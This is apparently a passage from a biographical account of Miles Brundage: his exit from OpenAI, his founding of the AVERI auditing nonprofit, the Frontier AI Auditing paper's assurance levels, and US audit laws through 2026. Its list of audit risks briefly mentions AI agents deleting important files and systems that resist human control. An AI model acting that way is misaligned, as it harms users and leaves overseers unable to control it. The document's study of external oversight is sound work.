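He expected the West to stay well ahead of China, but he thought autocratic countries had enough chips and good enough algorithms to build very sophisticated systems anyway, so winning the race would not remove the danger. Someone who favors racing could accept all of this and still conclude that the West should move faster. The two sides disagree about whether cooperation can work. Brundage acknowledged the main obstacle, which is that countries find it hard to prove they are keeping an arms control agreement without giving away secrets. He told people who called him naive that international cooperation has often been essential to managing catastrophic risks, but he gave no examples in the post.

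His point about cutting corners has better support, at least for companies. Steven Adler, who managed product safety at OpenAI before moving to its governance work, described the process in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He said that when a competitor allowed some use of its AI without a particular guardrail, OpenAI gave that meaningful weight in deciding whether to allow it too. The added harm looked small each time because a competitor already allowed the same use. Adler feared that companies reasoning this way would keep undercutting one another.

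Brundage was sad to see the field polarize between people worried about AI and people excited by it, because he thought there was plenty of reason for both. He argued that AI's benefits need deliberate policy as much as its risks do, as the benefits of electricity and modern medicine did, because people start out with unequal wealth and access to technology.

He named six topics for future research and expected to narrow them down later:

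- **Assessing and forecasting AI progress.** Commercial and academic incentives skew the existing work, so he saw an opening for nonprofits. He also wanted to know why some problems come to seem urgent and others don't.
- **Regulating the safety and security of frontier AI.** He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of catastrophic harm within a few years at most. That left little time to set up new institutions, so he was interested in existing legal powers and in how the European Union would apply its AI Act.
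- **The economic effects of AI.** He thought it likely that within years, not decades, AI could produce enough growth for people to retire early and live well, if governments shared out the gains. In the near term he worried about people who badly want work. He also wanted someone to compare a "robot tax" with a tax on computing power.
- **Speeding up beneficial uses.** One concern was a growing gap between free and paid AI, which could divide people into "cognitive haves and have-nots".
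- **Governing computing power.** Public research lagged behind the industry. People in the labs already knew that a model could perform better if it used more computing power while answering, and outsiders had only begun to study what this meant for policy.
- **"AI grand strategy".** This was his name for the overall plan. Spreading development among many companies guards against concentrated power, but it also spreads safety experts thinly. One idea was to give several countries a veto over large uses of computing power. Another was a "social cost of silicon", a single figure for AI's overall impact modeled on the social cost of carbon in climate policy.

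The last topic is the vaguest, and he acknowledged that research on it might turn out to be vacuous. He also criticized other people's proposals. He called racing a competitor as fast as possible a bad idea, and said that the idea of a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, was vague.

### The team's end and OpenAI's offer

The economists who had worked under Pamela Mishkin moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The rest of the AGI Readiness team went to other teams. Brundage was helping transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building. He didn't say who had decided to split up his team, or whether it would have survived if he had stayed.

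Both teams later ran into trouble. Altman had announced Achiam's team, meant to promote the company's mission, only a month before Brundage left. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Gizmodo, relaying a report in WIRED, wrote that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing the economists' negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace, and that at least two employees had reportedly quit over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, reportedly told colleagues that the team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. These are allegations by people who left, but they resemble Brundage's complaint about publishing.

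Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit. OpenAI offered the project funding, credits for using its models and early access to new ones, and promised not to review the project's work before publication. He appreciated the offer but had not accepted it, because doing so could reduce the project's independence or appear to. He intended to decide with his future colleagues, weighing that risk against the research the support would make possible. The promise removed only part of the risk. A company that doesn't review drafts can still decline to renew a grant, and researchers who depend on early access to its models have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

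### What his exit meant

Many observers took the news as a sign that OpenAI was giving up on safety. Obsolete wrote that OpenAI "as we knew it, is dead". In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, Meyer (2024) called the end of the team another sign that the company's focus was shifting.

Several safety staff had left OpenAI or changed roles in the months before Brundage's departure. In May 2024 the company disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, a year after announcing it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness for catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning, though it told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee,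 told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. The figure is his own count, but the decline is hard to dispute.

Very little of this evidence comes from Brundage. He said he was excited to see OpenAI keep increasing its investment in safety culture, and he advised most people who could get a job there to take it. He thought safety and security staff were especially useful at OpenAI, while policy researchers like him could more often do better outside. Meyer quotes his complaint that companies won't necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, but omits his note that he didn't mean OpenAI specifically. Meyer also reports that Brundage said OpenAI placed increasingly restrictive limits on his research, but Brundage had attributed the limits to the company's high profile and had not said that its rules got stricter.

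Others have suggested motives that Brundage did not mention. Meyer suggests that OpenAI had "layered" him, Silicon Valley slang for putting newly hired senior people over an early employee, and that losing the economists to Chatterji may have finally prompted him to leave. The timing fits, but Brundage thanked his managers for giving him more responsibility over the years, and he did not immediately respond to Meyer's request for comment. Obsolete suggests a link to OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company. Brundage had worried when OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, but came to accept it after studying the details. He didn't mention the new plans in his post.

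Obsolete also suggests that a safety researcher who is unhappy with a lab might keep quiet to avoid scaring away other careful people, whose presence could matter a great deal if that lab builds AGI first. Brundage did write that culture matters at these companies because regulation leaves so many decisions to their staff. A weakness of the theory is that both praise and criticism of OpenAI would count as evidence of discontent. The article acknowledges that Brundage may simply have had few complaints.

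His restraint doesn't prove that he was content, either, since Altman had commented on a draft of the post and Brundage was still considering OpenAI's offer of support. His farewell message to colleagues, which Obsolete reprints, is a little sharper. He told them that they had limited time to improve the company's culture and processes, and that OpenAI would make bad decisions if it gave in to groupthink. He wrote that raising concerns was their "obligation" and usually had milder consequences than people feared.

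Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage on the team, left later that year. She wrote in her farewell message that she could now pursue the mission better elsewhere because he had left and the team had ended. She was glad OpenAI had supported "slightly weird" policy research on subjects such as dangerous capabilities and whether AI might be sentient, but she no longer saw a place for herself to do it there. The loss of so many people who had shaped the culture also unsettled her. She urged those who stayed to consider that current safety methods might not be enough for much more powerful systems.

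Campbell repeated the main point under oath in May 2026, as a witness for Elon Musk in his suit against Altman and OpenAI. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that members of the team could look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Her 2024 message is better evidence than her testimony because she wrote it well over a year before Musk's lawyers called her as a witness.

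Adler, whose last work at OpenAI included research on AGI readiness, also left in late 2024. According to Fortune (2025), when he announced his departure in January, he called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" and said no lab had a solution to alignment, the problem of keeping AI working toward human goals. Like Brundage, he was criticizing the whole industry.

Brundage's resignation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was abandoning safety. The breakup of his team is somewhat stronger evidence that OpenAI valued one kind of safety work less. The company kept jobs open for the team's members, but Campbell, at least, had no obvious way to continue the same work there.

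## Independent research and the founding of AVERI (late 2024 to December 2026)

Brundage worked as an independent researcher for his first months after leaving OpenAI. At the end of December 2024 he made a public bet with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his skepticism about generative AI. They listed ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give \$2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give \$20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

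At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Some of the tasks are fairly modest, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without inventing cases, but three require AI to produce books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so it must manage at least one of those three even if it does everything else. His bet is bold, given that his failed forecasts for 2017 had all overestimated progress. The bet was still open in December 2026, with a year to run.

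In April 2025 Brundage argued for a deal between the US and China on AI, in keeping with his view that a zero-sum race would push companies to cut corners. In August he proposed "Operation Patchlight", a plan to use advanced AI to strengthen cyber defense. The argument of the 2024 paper on computing power had depended on someone building such defenses before weaker actors caught up. A deal with China would need a way for each side to check on the other without learning its secrets. His next project focused on such checks, beginning with companies.

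### AVERI's people, money and purpose

Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US nonprofit, in 2025 and launched it on January 15, 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he named six colleagues: Sean McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. Max Henderson and Mike McCormick sit on the board with him. The advisers are Dean Ball, David Duvenaud, Bri Treece, José Hernández-Orallo and Gillian Hadfield, who had worked with Brundage on the 2020 and 2024 papers.

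By its launch, AVERI had raised \$7.5 million toward its goal of \$13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of work, according to Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Its named donors are Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks. Several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, also donated.

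AVERI promotes audits but doesn't plan to make a business of them. "We're not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers," Brundage told Kahn. He expected accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do that work while AVERI studied what a good audit involves and how to get companies to accept one. AVERI does plan some pilot audits to show that a new kind of audit is possible. An organization that doesn't sell audits can write strict standards without losing customers, though it still needs companies willing to take part in the pilots.

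AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organizations that test AI, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a "gold" one that would settle practical questions, such as when a company must share details of its training process and whether auditors should work on company laptops. McGregor built BenchRisk, which rates the quality of AI benchmarks (standardized tests). An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private tests without publishing their contents.

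Brundage thinks people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on auditing, because ordinary technologies already get more outside scrutiny than AI does. As a rough check, he asked several AI systems to score technologies on the scrutiny they receive. AI scored far below the others, and scrutiny tended to jump after accidents that killed many people. He told readers not to take the details too seriously. The history of drug regulation is better evidence, since the US began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one of them killed more than 100 people in 1937.

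Brundage is AVERI's executive director. His profile on the website of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also lists him as a non-resident senior fellow there and an adviser to Epoch AI and RAND. He also belongs to two expert groups, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group and a CNAS forum on AI governance.

### What the auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out the proposal in full on the day of the launch. Its 48 authors don't all endorse every claim in it. Six of them had also worked with Brundage on the 2024 paper on computing power: Girish Sastry, Markus Anderljung, Cullen O'Keefe, Robert Trager, Adrian Weller and Yoshua Bengio.

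A frontier AI audit, as they define it, has two parts. Independent experts check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and they judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. In both parts they use information that the public can't see. The authors want audits to cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with building biological weapons.
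- **Unintended system behavior**, from an AI agent deleting important files to a system that resists human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

They compared this list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This is reassuring about past harms, but it can't show whether the list covers harms that haven't happened yet. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

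Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company. Much outside testing looks at a single model, and an accurate finding about one model can still mislead people about the company's overall risk. A company might run a riskier version internally than the one it sells, or change a filter the week after the audit. Two systems that are each safe alone might be dangerous when connected. A company might also protect its public product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, which would give a thief the model without the product's safeguards. Auditors therefore need to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its software.

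The paper proposes that private organizations do most of this work under public oversight. Governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Its authors doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI.

### One claim at four levels of assurance

No audit can check everything, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a finding deserves. The costs below are loose estimates, and the dates are the paper's guesses as of January 2026.

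| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | \$300,000 to \$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | \$1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

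Suppose a company claims that it tested a new model for hacking ability before release, and that the version on sale can't give serious help with a cyberattack. Suppose it also secretly runs a second version for its own staff, without safeguards.

At AAL-1, the auditor sends requests to several versions of the model from outside, reads the model's written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It runs its own hacking tests, reads the documents it receives and interviews a few key people. After three weeks, it might report that it found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of attack, but it could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out. It would also have to take the company's word that customers get the same model, and it would have no reason to suspect that the second version exists.

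AAL-2 gives the auditor partial access to the model's internals and to company records. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own hacking tests, compares the tested model with the one on sale, and asks staff in different departments whether they followed the release rules. These checks could expose sloppy work or a company that reported only its best results. The auditor can now confirm much of the company's claim from direct evidence, but could still miss a second version of the model if it falls outside the sample.

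At AAL-3, the auditor has full access to every model and can investigate anything in the company. The auditor also compares the company's computing power with what its known projects used, an idea from Brundage's 2020 paper. A large gap would suggest a hidden model, so the second version becomes much harder to conceal. The auditor could report that it knew of every major training run and deployment. But someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on this in a very high-stakes case, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring.

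AAL-4 is meant to satisfy that person too. Several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, use logs that reveal any tampering, and take apart sample chips to look for hidden changes. Whistleblowers can earn a bounty for reporting computing power the company left out of its accounts. The auditors could then confirm the claim even if they assumed the company had tried to fool them, although a completely new trick might still work. The authors call this "treaty-grade" assurance and think it could let the US and China check each other's compliance with basic safety standards.

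They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. Audits at the two recommended levels are much better at finding mistakes than fraud, so for now the proposal is least useful to the people who most distrust AI companies.

The higher levels also require that companies and auditors can work together without exposing secrets. In January the authors knew of confidential tests only on small systems not in commercial use. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes further work by August, including a confidential biosecurity benchmark whose secure computation took just over a minute. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of a related effort that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". These are useful steps,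 but hiding test questions is far easier than accounting for everything a company does.

### Who pays, who is qualified and what counts as passing

Brundage's 2020 paper had left open who should pay for audits. In the new one, he and his colleagues warn more bluntly about auditors depending on their clients for income. They cite Enron and Wirecard, where auditors relied on a few large clients and missed enormous frauds. They say payment must never depend on an audit's result, but admit that an auditor may still go easy on a company to win its next contract. In other industries, regulators worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that auditors would struggle to stay below those levels.

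The authors suggest that insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. They don't choose between these options because there is little evidence about how well each works. They call for progress by the end of 2026. They require the money to come from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3. Insurers look like the best candidates, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. But an insurer cares only about the losses it covers, and the authors doubt that insurance suits the most uncertain dangers of developing frontier models.

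Changing who pays would not remove a company's control over access. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the results of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR a version without guardrails and access to the model's raw reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which helps readers judge the findings but doesn't give METR final control over what it publishes about them.

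Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than outside evaluators had received before. METR also assessed the risks of AI that companies use internally, as the auditing paper recommends. Three METR employees co-wrote that paper, so METR's support for the idea is unsurprising.

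Expertise may be an even tighter limit than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, and AI companies can offer them more money. Brundage proposes building "dream teams" from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, AI safety nonprofits and universities. He and his colleagues also propose certifying auditors, giving academics extra training, and letting people who recently left an AI company work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Mixed teams could help, but nobody has yet shown that they can do this work at the scale Brundage and his colleagues want. They note that when many organizations share a job, each may feel less responsible for the result.

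The paper also warns that audits could turn into box-ticking. Once a measure becomes a target, companies learn to meet it without becoming safer, and written standards can take years to update while AI changes in months. The paper proposes keeping the goals general, letting auditors choose their methods and setting up a body to "audit the auditors", which would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board that the US created after the Enron scandal. Creating the new body would require legislation, so in the meantime pressure would have to come from customers, investors and insurers.

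Even a rigorous audit needs a standard to measure a company against. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. An auditor could therefore correctly report that a company had followed its policy, even if the policy was weak. The paper acknowledges this gap but doesn't propose standards to fill it.

AVERI has its own conflicts of interest to manage. Brundage says that no donor provides most of its funding. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free credits to use their models. AVERI accepts such credits but takes no cash from frontier developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). It does accept cash from some of their employees. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more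 accountability. That may well be true, but AI experts often own shares in the companies they worked for, and his launch post doesn't name these donors.

The AI Underwriting Company has a more direct interest. It writes standards for AI and values audits as a way to check compliance with them, as Brundage told Kahn. Two of its employees helped write the auditing paper, which cites the company's underwriting standard as an example, and so did Treece, who works at Fathom, another donor. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the paper asks auditors to disclose their financial ties, and AVERI should do the same in full before it runs pilot audits.

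### Audits become law and policy

In *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*, an April 2026 podcast, Rozenshtein and Brundage discussed the weaknesses of California's and New York's AI laws and the case for auditing whole organizations. Illinois went further than either state in early July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law requires frontier developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party for a compliance audit every year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). It was the first US law to require such audits, and the requirement starts in January 2028.

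The strongest outside criticism came during the debate on that bill. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade group, testified that companies would face fines of up to \$3 million even though there were no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods for such audits. The state senate's Republican leader complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then added rules on who may conduct an audit and what it must include.

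NetChoice was largely right about the facts. Brundage and his coauthors had written in January that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria existed. Unlike NetChoice, they concluded that demand for audits should grow fast enough to build the profession but not so fast that firms produce poor audits. Illinois left about 18 months between signing and the first audits, which will test whether that balance is possible.

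The Illinois act bars financial interests between an auditor and the developer, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). But the developer still hires the auditor. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the accountability "real, if modest." It says that other states should define what an adequate safety framework is and that auditors need better methods.

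A 269-page discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, included a section on third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, later turned part of the draft into a separate bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

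On December 3, 2026, the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to hire an external auditor by December 31. The six companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. As worded, the commitment to hire an auditor seems to allow anything from a few weeks of AAL-1 testing to years of close inspection.
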